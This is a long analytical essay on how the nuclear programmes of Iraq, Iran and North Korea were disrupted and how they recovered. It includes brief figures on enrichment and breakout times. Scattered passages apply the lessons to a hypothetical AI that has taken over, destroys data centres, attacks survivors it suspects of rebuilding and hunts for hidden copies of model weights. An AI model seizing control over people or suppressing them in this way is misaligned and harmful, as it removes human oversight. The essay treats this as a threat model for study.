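Saddam also freed Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter the Israelis. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Most of that growth came years after the strike. *Nuclear* (2004), by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion, dates the first enrichment office to January 1982 and puts its staff at no more than several hundred. Iraq took serious steps to build nuclear infrastructure only in 1987 and 1988, towards the end of its war with Iran.

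The scientists spent much of the time in between on methods that failed. One team worked until mid-1987 on gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers. Jafar's team worked on electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam with a large magnet. The lighter uranium-235 atoms bend slightly more sharply, so they land in a separate collector. In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) describes a nervous Jafar reporting in April 1987 that the pilot trials still gave no reliable results after massive spending.

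Nobody wanted to tell Saddam that the nuclear programme was behind schedule. When the scientists could no longer hide the delays, they blamed an agency run by his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, and Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of the programme. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, credits some of the later progress to Kamil's decision to ignore Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad. In August 1988 German engineers brought European centrifuge designs to Baghdad, and Iraqi engineers copied them at once. Six years of work had produced little despite Saddam's determination and ample money, and progress improved after the reorganisation and foreign help.

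By early 1991 Iraq had several thousand people working on the programme, one centrifuge running on a test stand, and EMIS equipment that had produced micrograms of enriched uranium. Jafar had estimated in 1990 that a planned plant of 1,000 centrifuges would be ready by 1993 or 1994. Albright thought Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. Braut-Hegghammer also expects that Iraq would have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. The strike on Osirak probably delayed a bomb by several years if Iraq could have cheated inspectors there, but if inspectors would have stopped Iraq, the strike helped turn a drifting effort into one a few years from success.

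After the invasion of Kuwait, Saddam's government also began a "crash programme" to make a single bomb from the highly enriched fuel that France and Russia had supplied for research reactors. It planned to enrich some of the fuel further in a small cascade of 50 centrifuges. The fuel included about 12 kilograms of 93 per cent enriched uranium that France had shipped in 1980 and that had survived the bombing of Osirak. Inspectors were monitoring the fuel, so using it would have been an open breakout, after nine years in which Iraq had pursued a sneak-out. The war began before Iraq had built the bomb, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

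Foreign governments and inspectors had missed most of this. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (June 1983), the CIA called the Israeli strike a significant setback but thought it had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. Iraq had stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty on Jafar's advice, partly so that inspectors could confirm the destruction of Osirak. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse buildings, hide sources of heat and fit walls that would blow away and leave the structure standing. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* calls the discovery of the EMIS programme the biggest shock of the postwar inspections. The programme's research buildings were at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre where the IAEA had been checking Iraq's declared fuel.

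### What the war and the inspectors destroyed

In 1991 coalition aircraft destroyed the uranium extraction plant at Al-Qaim, devastated much of Tuwaitha and largely destroyed the two EMIS plants. They also damaged Al-Athir, a high-explosives site where Iraq had secretly planned to design and assemble weapons. But they missed the centrifuge research site at Rashdiya and the planned centrifuge plant at Al Furat, because nobody outside Iraq had identified them.

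The inspectors had to find much of the rest themselves. Iraq left its secret programme out of its first declaration, in April 1991, and Kamil ordered staff to collect and hide the incriminating papers and equipment. That summer IAEA inspectors seized EMIS components. Iraq then admitted to a large enrichment programme, dug up the equipment it had buried and handed it over for destruction. In September the inspectors seized weapons documents, and Iraq admitted what Al-Athir was for. The IAEA demolished the site the following year. The highly enriched fuel left the country, and inspectors closed and sealed a small uranium mine.

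After Kamil fled Iraq in August 1995, the country handed over material that inspectors had not found in four years of intrusive inspection. It included more than 500,000 pages of documents, 17 tonnes of the special steel that centrifuges need, and enough carbon fibre for over 1,000 centrifuges, according to exportcontrols.info. Iraq had planned to build about that many centrifuges before the war.

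By October 1997 the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq still had any physical capability to make useful amounts of bomb material. Iraq still had plenty of uranium, but it was of little use without working plants to convert and enrich it. Iraq had bought about 486 tons of yellowcake, the powder that mills make from ore, and making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes roughly six tonnes of natural uranium.

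### What the scientists kept

The Iraqi government tried to keep its experts available. From 1992 Kamil spread them among military research and production sites, and one scientist told the Survey Group that the aim was to keep researchers together for a future weapons programme. Some helped rebuild the country's infrastructure. Others worked on a rail gun, which fires projectiles electromagnetically, or used old EMIS equipment in a laboratory that implanted charged atoms in materials. The government restricted their foreign travel and prevented them from leaving their jobs. Kay (2003), who was then leading the Survey Group, told Congress in *Statement on the Interim Progress Report* that some key technical groups had stayed largely intact. Some scientists believed they were being kept for a restart, but none could produce orders or plans to prove it.

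Mahdi Obeidi, who headed the centrifuge programme before 1991, buried centrifuge designs and parts in his garden, which gave him the title of his memoir, *The Bomb in My Garden*. A restarted programme could have used them as a starting point, since Iraq had struggled to design a working centrifuge until the German engineers arrived. The IAEA knew that centrifuge documents were missing, and its inspectors never received a full set of the German papers.

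The Survey Group's report, which identifies Obeidi only by his former job, is inconsistent about whether he acted on orders. Its summary suggests that he acted on his own, while a later passage says that he claimed official approval but apparently broke the government's rules. The policy may have changed. In 1991 Kamil had ordered a senior scientist to keep at least one complete set of the nuclear documents and some equipment. After Kamil defected, the government was handing such material over, and anyone still keeping it could have been breaking the new instructions.

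The buried parts would have saved a new team some of the design work and little else. The Survey Group judged that Iraq would have had to redevelop and test its manufacturing methods, build thousands of centrifuges, learn to operate them together and produce tonnes of uranium gas to feed them. Survivors of an AI takeover who had buried a copy of a model's weights would be much further along, because the weights are a finished, trained model rather than a design for one.

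### The estimate of October 2002

Five months before the invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate of the country's weapons programmes. Its published summary, *Key Judgments* (2002), shows most agencies thought Iraq had started reconstituting its nuclear programme in about December 1998, when UN inspectors left. They estimated that Iraq could make a weapon "within several months to a year" if it got enough fissile material from abroad. Without it, they thought Iraq probably could not make one "until 2007 to 2009", because it lacked experience with centrifuge plants and would have trouble obtaining equipment and expertise. CBS News reports that the agencies had high confidence in the first timeline and moderate confidence in the second.

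Two years later the Survey Group, by then under Charles Duelfer, concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to rebuild it had "progressively decayed". It found no attempt after 1991 to make fissile material, develop a weapon or buy uranium. When a Ugandan businessman offered to sell Iraq uranium in 2001, the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi turned him down, saying that Iraq was under sanctions and did not deal in such materials.

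The longer American timeline, five to seven years, may have been a reasonable estimate of how long a country would need to redevelop centrifuges, build thousands of them and learn to run them, but American analysts were wrong to think that Iraq had started. The shorter timeline is harder to defend, although nobody had a chance to test it. The Survey Group found no sign that Iraq could cast and machine highly enriched uranium, or that it had advanced its weapon design since 1991. Even if Iraq had been given bomb material, the lack of which was its biggest obstacle, it would still have had a good deal of preparation to do.

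Much of the case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme rested on its attempts to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuge rotors. The text of the estimate in the Parliament of Australia's *A Comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* describes the tubes, along with attempts to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, as "compelling evidence" of a nuclear programme. Investigators concluded after the war that Iraq had wanted the tubes for conventional artillery rockets. Specialists at the US Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, already thought in 2002 that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. Another reason for doubt at the time was that Iraq's engineers had concentrated on carbon-fibre rotors before 1991, so returning to aluminium would have meant setting aside much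 of what they had learned.

Some of the other activity was real but had another purpose. In 2002 Iraq was acquiring a production line for magnets and equipment for winding carbon fibre, and it had set up a new department for rotating machinery, all of which could have helped a centrifuge programme. The Survey Group found that Iraq intended it for missiles and other military or commercial products, and saw no sign of renewed nuclear work. The American analysts knew that Saddam had wanted a bomb, had kept his scientists and was buying suspicious equipment, and they inferred a programme that did not exist. They also had very few sources inside Iraq. Duelfer attributed the error to a lack of "ground truth", according to PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD* (2004). Inspectors could have supplied some, but they had been away for almost four years and returned only in late November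 2002, after the estimate was finished.

### Whether attacks raise the will to rebuild

Saddam's response to the Israeli strike on Osirak is the main evidence that bombing can make a government more determined to get nuclear weapons. Several of his scientists say the strike had this effect. Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005) reports that Jafar's memoir dates the quest for nuclear weapons to the attack. But scientists who had worked on a secret bomb had a reason to blame Israel for it, and Saddam was interested in a bomb before the strike. In 1975 he publicly described the purchase from France as the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Iraq had also been at war with Iran since September 1980, which gave him another reason to want a bomb. The strike probably turned a loose ambition into an organised programme, though the war may have contributed.

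The coalition bombed Iraq far more heavily in 1991 than Israel had in 1981, and got the opposite result. Saddam had probably not lost interest in nuclear weapons, since senior Iraqis told the Survey Group they assumed he would restart the programme once sanctions ended. But after 1991 inspectors were searching his factories, and sanctions had cut his income and restricted his imports. Ending the sanctions mattered more to him than nuclear weapons did. After the 1981 strike he still had oil revenue, foreign suppliers and his scientists, so making him angrier mattered much more because he could act on it.

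Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack also depends on how advanced the programme is. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she proposes that a state with very little nuclear industry may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while a state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and has more reason to. States in between might do either. She calls this a hypothesis, and there is little evidence to test it with, because she counts only three discriminate attacks on nuclear infrastructure up to 2011. Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*, report that she also considered Iraq's situation unique and warned against using it to predict the effect of attacks elsewhere.

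The same difference would probably matter under a hostile AI. If an AI with partial control destroyed one data centre but left people their money and chip factories, it could expect them to hide the next one and spend more on it. An AI with near-total control could do what the coalition did after 1991 and continue for as long as it liked, so survivors might have no way to start rebuilding even if they were desperate to.

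### How far the capability decayed

Iraq's programme declined for several reasons whose effects are hard to separate. Bombs and inspectors destroyed the plants, sanctions reduced the money, and Saddam chose not to restart. Nobody measured how much the scientists had forgotten. The Iraq Survey Group relied heavily on interviews with former officials, who had good reason after the invasion to play down what they could have done. Its conclusion about the plants is more reliable than its conclusion about expertise, because investigators could visit the sites and see whether anyone had rebuilt them.

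The decay was also uneven over time. From 1991 to 1996 the economy shrank and the government moved its nuclear scientists to other work. In 1997 a new head of the military industries abolished the extra pay for former weapons staff. Then the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for civilian needs, eased the shortage of money. The government raised the scientists' salaries, bought new laboratory equipment and paid for university programmes in which they could teach younger people. The head of the old weapons-design team worked on a rail gun, which could have helped future weapons research if developed much further. Iraq had therefore begun to restore some skills, although it had no enrichment plant in which to use them. Keeping its capability low would have meant continuing the restrictions, which were already looser by 2002 than they had been ten years earlier.

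Iraq's nuclear programme was as hard to monitor as it was to restrain. Before 1991 outsiders missed a programme with thousands of staff. In 2002 American analysts read too much into the activity they saw, perhaps partly because Iraq had fooled their predecessors. Saddam was no better informed. In the autumn of 1990 Kamil wrongly told him that Iraq was on the threshold of nuclear weapons. An AI might watch people much more closely than these observers could watch Iraq. But if it missed something once, it would have reason to treat ambiguous activity as an attempt to rebuild, and it could then attack survivors for a programme they did not have.

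## Iran's nuclear programme after sabotage, agreed limits and air strikes

Iran's nuclear programme has had five major setbacks since 2003. Its leaders halted organised work on weapons that year. Saboteurs later wrecked centrifuges, and assassins killed scientists. A 2015 agreement shrank the enrichment programme. Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025 and began a longer campaign in February 2026. Iran has always said its programme is peaceful. Because Iran lost different parts of its programme at different times, it is easier to see how quickly each part comes back than in Iraq, which lost almost everything at once in 1991.

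### The weapons work that stopped in 2003

Around the end of the 1990s Iran began the AMAD Plan, an organised project to design nuclear warheads, under the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Iran's leaders halted it in late 2003, when American troops had just occupied Iraq and inspectors were asking about an enrichment plant at Natanz that Iranian exiles had exposed the year before. In 2005 American intelligence agencies still had high confidence that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. In November 2007 they judged, also with high confidence, that it had stopped its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003.

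The agencies used "weapons programme" to mean weapon design and secret enrichment, but not the declared enrichment at Natanz. Iran suspended the Natanz enrichment too, under an arrangement with Britain, France and Germany, but resumed it in early 2006. The halt in weapons work probably did little to delay a bomb, because Iran had no highly enriched uranium. The agencies thought in 2007 that Iran would probably not have enough for a bomb until some time between 2010 and 2015.

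Iran's warhead designers kept much of what they would need to resume work. In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about 55,000 pages of AMAD documents and a similar number of computer files. Iran called them fakes, but David Albright and other outside specialists who examined them judged them genuine. The documents include plans from 2003 to move some of the work into research with a plausible civilian purpose and keep the rest secret. Fakhrizadeh later ran a defence ministry research organisation, SPND, that employed many of his former staff. Iran therefore preserved more than Iraq, where centrifuge designs had survived in one man's garden.

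Nobody knows how long a restart would take, because there is no public evidence that Iran has attempted one on the old scale. The IAEA concluded in December 2015 that some weapons work had continued after 2003 in a less organised form. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009, and judged that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific research and acquiring certain technical skills. Albright thinks the archive shows that Iran got further. In March 2025 American agencies still believed that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised a return to weapons work. But the New York Times had reported a month earlier that a team of Iranian scientists was looking for a cruder design that Iran could build in months instead of a year or more. If that report was right, Iran was shortening its weaponisation time without formally restarting the programme.

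### Stuxnet and the killing of scientists

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in June 2010, attacked the centrifuges at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It infected the industrial controllers that set rotor speed, made the rotors spin too fast and then far too slowly, and hid the changes from the operators. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it may have broken about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges then installed.

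IAEA inspectors counted about 4,900 centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz in mid-2009, fewer than 4,000 in early 2010 and about 4,800 that November. Iran's monthly output of low-enriched uranium rose during 2010 because the remaining machines ran better. Obama administration officials still estimated that the sabotage had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. They were comparing the programme with the larger one they thought Iran would otherwise have had, which nobody could observe.

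Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that Stuxnet may have ultimately helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers could fix. Iran plausibly learned to run its centrifuges better as a result, but every centrifuge that broke also used up special steel and carbon fibre that Iran had trouble buying abroad.

Assassins killed four Iranian scientists between January 2010 and January 2012, and Fakhrizadeh in November 2020. Iran blamed Israel. Another physicist, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bomb attack in 2010 and became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation a few months later. The killings had no visible effect on the number of centrifuges or the amount of enriched uranium, probably because the industry had thousands of staff and established procedures. They may have affected weapon design more, since it needs fewer people with rarer skills, but that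 work is the hardest for outsiders to observe.

Within a week of Fakhrizadeh's death, the Iranian parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20 per cent, and Iran began in January 2021. An explosion that April cut the power at Natanz and damaged many centrifuges, and five days later Iran was enriching to 60 per cent. It had responded to the sabotage by using its remaining centrifuges to enrich further, which shortened its breakout time. It may have wanted to do this anyway, since talks on reviving the 2015 agreement had just begun and a more dangerous stockpile gave it something to bargain with.

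In July 2020, a fire and explosion destroyed a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. This had a more lasting consequence, because Iran announced that it would build the replacement inside a nearby mountain, at a site Western analysts call Pickaxe Mountain.

### The 2015 agreement and how Iran recovered from it

By January 2016 Iran had carried out its side of the nuclear deal. It moved about 13,000 of its 19,000 centrifuges into storage monitored by the IAEA. It shipped some 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to at most 3.67 per cent. It stopped enriching at Fordow, a mountain plant that Western governments had exposed in 2009. It filled the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete, which blocked its easiest route to plutonium. Together these measures lengthened Iran's breakout time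 from two or three months to the one year the negotiators wanted.

The uranium was the only large loss Iran could not easily reverse. Iran kept its engineers, its spare centrifuges and a small research programme on faster models. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and brought back sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, then exceeded the cap on its stockpile in July 2019. By early 2021 American officials estimated breakout time at about three or four months, so Iran had undone most of the agreement's effect on breakout time in less than two years.

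The estimate then fell well below its starting point because Iran was installing better centrifuges and stockpiling uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in February 2023 that Iran would need about 12 days to make enough material for one bomb. Secretary of State Antony Blinken put the time at one or two weeks in July 2024. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024) found in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that Iran could make more weapons-grade uranium in November than in August. In May 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, estimated that Iran would probably need less than a week to make enough for one bomb.

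Critics of the agreement had always objected that most of its limits would expire within 10 to 15 years, and that Iran could then legally expand its programme. Its defenders reply that Iran had no uranium enriched to 60 per cent until after the United States left the agreement. The limits held Iran at roughly a one-year breakout time for three and a half years, longer than any credible estimate of the delay caused by Stuxnet, but they lasted only as long as both the United States and Iran wanted them to.

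In February 2021, before the bombing began, Iran stopped allowing the extra inspections it had accepted. Since then the IAEA has not seen the workshops that make and assemble Iran's centrifuges, so Iran could have put machines aside for a hidden plant without the agency knowing.

### What the strikes of June 2025 destroyed

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, hitting Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan and attacking scientists in their homes. Israel claimed to have killed at least 14 scientists, including Abbasi, who had survived the attempt on his life 15 years earlier. On 22 June the United States dropped 14 of its largest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz from B-2 bombers and fired cruise missiles at Isfahan from a submarine. According to CNN, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff later told senators that the bombers had not used those bombs at Isfahan because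 its tunnels were too deep.

Officials immediately disagreed about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme. Trump said they had obliterated Iran's enrichment sites. Journalists then obtained an early, low-confidence DIA assessment that put the delay at less than six months. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, replied that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and the Israel Atomic Energy Commission said the strikes had set Iran back many years. The following week, a Pentagon spokesman estimated the delay at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could resume small-scale enrichment within months.

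| Estimate | Who gave it | What the figure covered |
|---|---|---|
| Months or less | Grossi | Getting a few cascades running again |
| Less than six months | DIA | Extra delay to a rushed bomb, with much of the uranium and many centrifuges intact |
| One to two years | Pentagon | The programme as a whole, with no published method |
| Years | CIA | Rebuilding destroyed plants, including one for turning uranium into metal |
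| Many years | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | The ability to develop weapons, lasting indefinitely if Iran could not get at nuclear material |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. Rebuilding an industry with around 20,000 centrifuges would take years, but Iran would not need most of it for one bomb. If it had saved a single cascade of 175 modern centrifuges, each doing about five SWU a year, it could enrich 60 per cent uranium into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb within about four weeks of the cascade running. The CIA's point about metal is a stronger reason to expect a long delay, because a bomb core is metal and Iran stored most of its highly enriched uranium as a gas. Even so, a workshop able to convert 28 kilograms could be far smaller than the plant the strikes destroyed.

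Later evidence suggests the DIA underestimated the damage to the centrifuges. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says the plants known to have been operating were destroyed or badly damaged. Iranian officials have said the damage stopped all enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. A year after the strikes, Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026) reported little movement at Natanz, Isfahan or Fordow. Grossi could still have been right that Iran could restart enrichment within months, because Iran may have chosen not to while American and Israeli aircraft could strike again.

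The Israeli estimate depended on Iran being unable to reach its nuclear material, but most of the material probably survived and Iran may still be able to get to it.

### The uranium that inspectors cannot count

The last detailed figures are in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to its governing board. On 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, and the agency estimated the other 8 from what Iran had told it and how the plants had run before. If enriched further, the stock is enough for ten weapons at about 42 kilograms each, which assumes very little waste, or nine with a quicker but more wasteful method.

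Iran also had about 6,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 5 per cent. This is enough in principle for up to 11 more bombs, but each would take roughly 12 times as much further enrichment as one made from the 60 per cent stock. Because Iran has lost most of its centrifuges, its small stock of highly enriched uranium matters far more than this larger one.

All these figures describe the day the bombing started. The IAEA normally maintains "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where material is, using seals, cameras and repeated measurements. It stopped inspecting when the attacks began and withdrew its staff by the end of the month. In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed on a way to resume inspections that September, but Iran ended the agreement in November after the agency's board passed a resolution against it. The agency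 now cannot give the size, composition or location of the stockpile. It normally aims to detect the diversion of fresh highly enriched uranium within a month, but by December 2026 it had not checked Iran's for nearly 18 months.

Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports an estimate by Albright's institute that 265 to 287 kilograms of the uranium may lie under Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow. That would leave roughly 75 to 95 kilograms, probably at Natanz. Nobody has independently confirmed the Fordow figure. The uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so a few people with ordinary vehicles could move enough for a bomb if they could reach it. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iran can still reach the Isfahan material through a narrow opening, although the agencies keep the site under constant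 surveillance.

Even if inspectors returned, they might not be able to account for all of Iran's highly enriched uranium. If they found 400 of the 441 kilograms, they would have to decide whether the other 41, almost enough for a bomb, had leaked from broken cylinders, lay under rubble or had gone to a hidden plant. The IAEA did eventually account for all of Iraq's reactor fuel, but Iraq had lost a war and had to let inspectors in.

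An AI that wanted to stop people rebuilding would have a harder version of this problem with stored model weights. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory wouldn't reveal the copy as it would a missing cylinder of uranium. The AI could find every copy it had on record and still not know whether there were others.

### The campaign that began in February 2026

Between the two rounds of bombing, Iran worked to make its sites harder to hit. By early February 2026 it had buried the middle and southern entrances to the Isfahan tunnels in soil, and it was strengthening two entrances at Pickaxe Mountain. It had also rebuilt Taleghan 2, a building at the Parchin military complex that Israel had bombed in October 2024. AMAD scientists had once used the site for tests with explosives, according to the archive. Satellite images taken little more than a year after the attack showed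 a concrete shell over the new building and earth on top of it, but could not show what was inside.

The IAEA had also seen regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its highly enriched uranium. It asked for access on 6 February, and Iran refused the same day. Earth over an entrance can protect uranium from bombs or commandos, but it also makes removing the uranium slower, so the images are weak evidence that Iran planned to use it.

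The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, two days after American-Iranian talks in Geneva. Their first strikes killed Khamenei. The damage to nuclear sites that the IAEA could see in commercial satellite images was modest compared with 2025. It found damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz and severe damage to a plant at Khondab, near Arak, that makes heavy water for reactors. An attack also damaged a structure about 350 metres from the nuclear power reactor at Bushehr. Satellite images may not show underground damage, but much of what the two countries most wanted to destroy in the nuclear programme was already in ruins or too deep to reach.

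A ceasefire followed on 8 April. In June, *Deal is reached to end Iran war* (Ahmed, Frankel and colleagues, 2026) noted that Iran still had its highly enriched uranium, one of the stated targets of the war. Under a memorandum the two governments signed that month, Iran was to dilute the stockpile and the United States was to waive sanctions (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). Dilution, which means mixing the uranium with less enriched material, would lengthen breakout time more than bombing the tunnels again. But the memorandum left the details to 60 days of talks. Fighting had resumed by July, and the talks ended in August without an agreement.

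Estimates of how long Iran would now need have become vaguer because analysts no longer know how many centrifuges or how much usable uranium Iran has. Experts quoted in Ynet's *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026), a Hebrew report from August, said Iran could build a bomb in less than a year. That estimate covers a whole weapon, while the week or two that American officials gave before the strikes covered only the uranium. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations told the New York Times that the capability was "largely still there". She is right about the uranium and probably about the expertise, but Iran has lost the large plants that made its breakout time so short.

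### The position in December 2026

The newest IAEA report, from 13 November, contains little about the bombed plants because the agency has not been inside them. The most serious concern in it is a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Iran says this plant was attacked too. The agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, although diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in the Isfahan tunnels. If it is there, Iran could have working centrifuges close to most of its highly enriched uranium. The plant could also be an empty hall, since Iran had only just declared it and nobody outside Iran has seen any equipment in it.

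Pickaxe Mountain is the other main worry. Cook (2026) reports in *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat* that neither the 2025 strikes nor the 2026 campaign touched it. It lies deeper than Fordow, up to 100 metres down in granite, and analysts doubt that even the largest American bunker-busting bombs could destroy it. Bermudez (2026) found more construction there in 2026 than in any earlier year, in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*.

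Iran has described the site since 2021 as a centrifuge factory. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, reported in *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) that Western intelligence agencies suspect Iran is also building an undeclared enrichment plant there. CSIS, another Washington think tank and the publisher of Bermudez's study, pointed out in 2025 that Iran might simply be finishing the factory it had announced. President Masoud Pezeshkian has said that satellite images cannot show for certain what is happening there and that IAEA inspectors should check, but his government has kept them out. Either facility would help Iran recover, because a factory could replace the centrifuges the strikes destroyed and an enrichment plant could run them.

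*Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reports that satellite analysts have since found Iran digging tunnels at another site, near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. Work began in December 2025, and images from 24 November 2026 show at least four active tunnel entrances. Albright's institute thinks nobody can rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks it could be a missile base, because the location and entrances resemble those of other missile bases in Iran. Iran has a record of hiding both nuclear plants and missiles inside mountains, and its missile bases have also been attacked. American analysts had the same difficulty telling a nuclear purpose from a conventional one with Iraq's aluminium tubes.

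Iran's expertise is harder to measure than its buildings. If the Israeli figure is right, Iran lost at least 14 senior specialists in 12 days, many more than in the previous 15 years. Some had worked on weapons, and their experience may be hard to replace. But many people in Iran know how to run centrifuges, because the country has done it on an industrial scale for almost 20 years. The bombing also could not erase what engineers had learned from the faster machines they developed after 2018. Iran would have to rebuild factories and obtain materials, but it would not have to rediscover how to enrich uranium. Iraq, by 2003, would have had to rediscover much of that knowledge.

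Iran's intent may have changed more than anything else since the strikes, and outsiders know least about it. Khamenei, who had publicly forbidden nuclear weapons, is dead. His son now leads the country but has not appeared in public since the war began. American intelligence agencies concluded in July that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). But a government can refuse concessions without deciding to build a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis about attacks suggests that Iran would recover quickly, since it had mastered enrichment and now has more reason to want a deterrent. Yet there is no public evidence that it has enriched uranium since June 2025. It may fear another attack, or it may be enriching uranium at an undiscovered site.

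Grossi said in mid-November that the IAEA did not know where Iran's nuclear material was and that Iran now tied the return of inspectors to a wider agreement, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026) reports in Arabic. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at a meeting of the agency's board the next day, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". On 26 November Trump said the United States would "definitely" hit Pickaxe Mountain if it attacked again, but added that it had seen no real activity there recently. Iran says no nuclear work is taking place at the site.

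In early December, an American naval blockade was still in place and the Strait of Hormuz was still closed to most shipping. Iran's foreign minister said on 5 December that talks remained possible if the United States was serious (Xinhua, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026). Qatar had proposed an interim deal in which the United States would lift the blockade and release some Iranian assets, and Iran would let inspectors into the bombed sites, with negotiations over the nuclear programme to follow (Xinhua, *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？*, 2026). Neither government had accepted the proposal, so the IAEA still had no date for its first count of the uranium since the bombing began.

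## Know-how lost and kept in other nuclear programmes

A nuclear programme needs material, equipment, skilled people, documents and a government that still wants a bomb to restart after a halt. Iraq and Iran each lost several of these at once. Other programmes lost fewer, so it is easier to see which losses caused the longest delays. North Korea twice stopped making plutonium but kept its plants. South Africa and Libya gave up their weapons programmes, and Syria lost a reactor and never replaced it. The United States kept its weapons but closed one factory, let the staff retire and later had to make that factory's product again.

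### North Korea's frozen plants

North Korea makes its plutonium at Yongbyon, where a plant makes uranium fuel, a small reactor irradiates it, and a reprocessing plant extracts the plutonium. In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze all three under IAEA monitoring and to stop building two larger reactors.

*Disabling DPRK Nuclear Facilities* (Albright and Brannan, 2007) reports that during the freeze North Korea maintained the reactor and the reprocessing plant but neglected the fuel plant, apparently because it already had plenty of fuel. The parts of the fuel plant that handled corrosive chemicals fell into disrepair after about a year. When the agreement collapsed in late 2002, North Korea restarted the reactor within months. It also said it had extracted plutonium from about 8,000 stored fuel rods in the first half of 2003.

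The fuel plant took far longer to recover. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited Yongbyon in 2007 and 2008, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008) includes his account. One building had decayed so badly that the North Koreans had abandoned it. Their makeshift replacement was still not in full operation in July 2007, more than four years after the freeze ended. The three plants shared a site and a government, so maintenance probably explains much of the difference, although North Korea also had less need to restore the fuel plant quickly.

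The freeze did the most lasting damage to the two unfinished reactors. Hecker thought neither could be salvaged and North Korea would have to start again. Without them, Yongbyon could make only about six kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. North Korea could therefore resume production quickly but could not expand it for years.

### Disablement measured in months

American officials wanted the next agreement to be harder to reverse. In talks with North Korea, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea, they proposed "disabling" the plants, which meant removing or damaging equipment so that restarting them would take longer. Some of the American options were effectively permanent, but North Korea would accept only temporary ones. By September 2007 the chief American negotiator, Christopher Hill, was looking for a set of steps that would take about a year to reverse.

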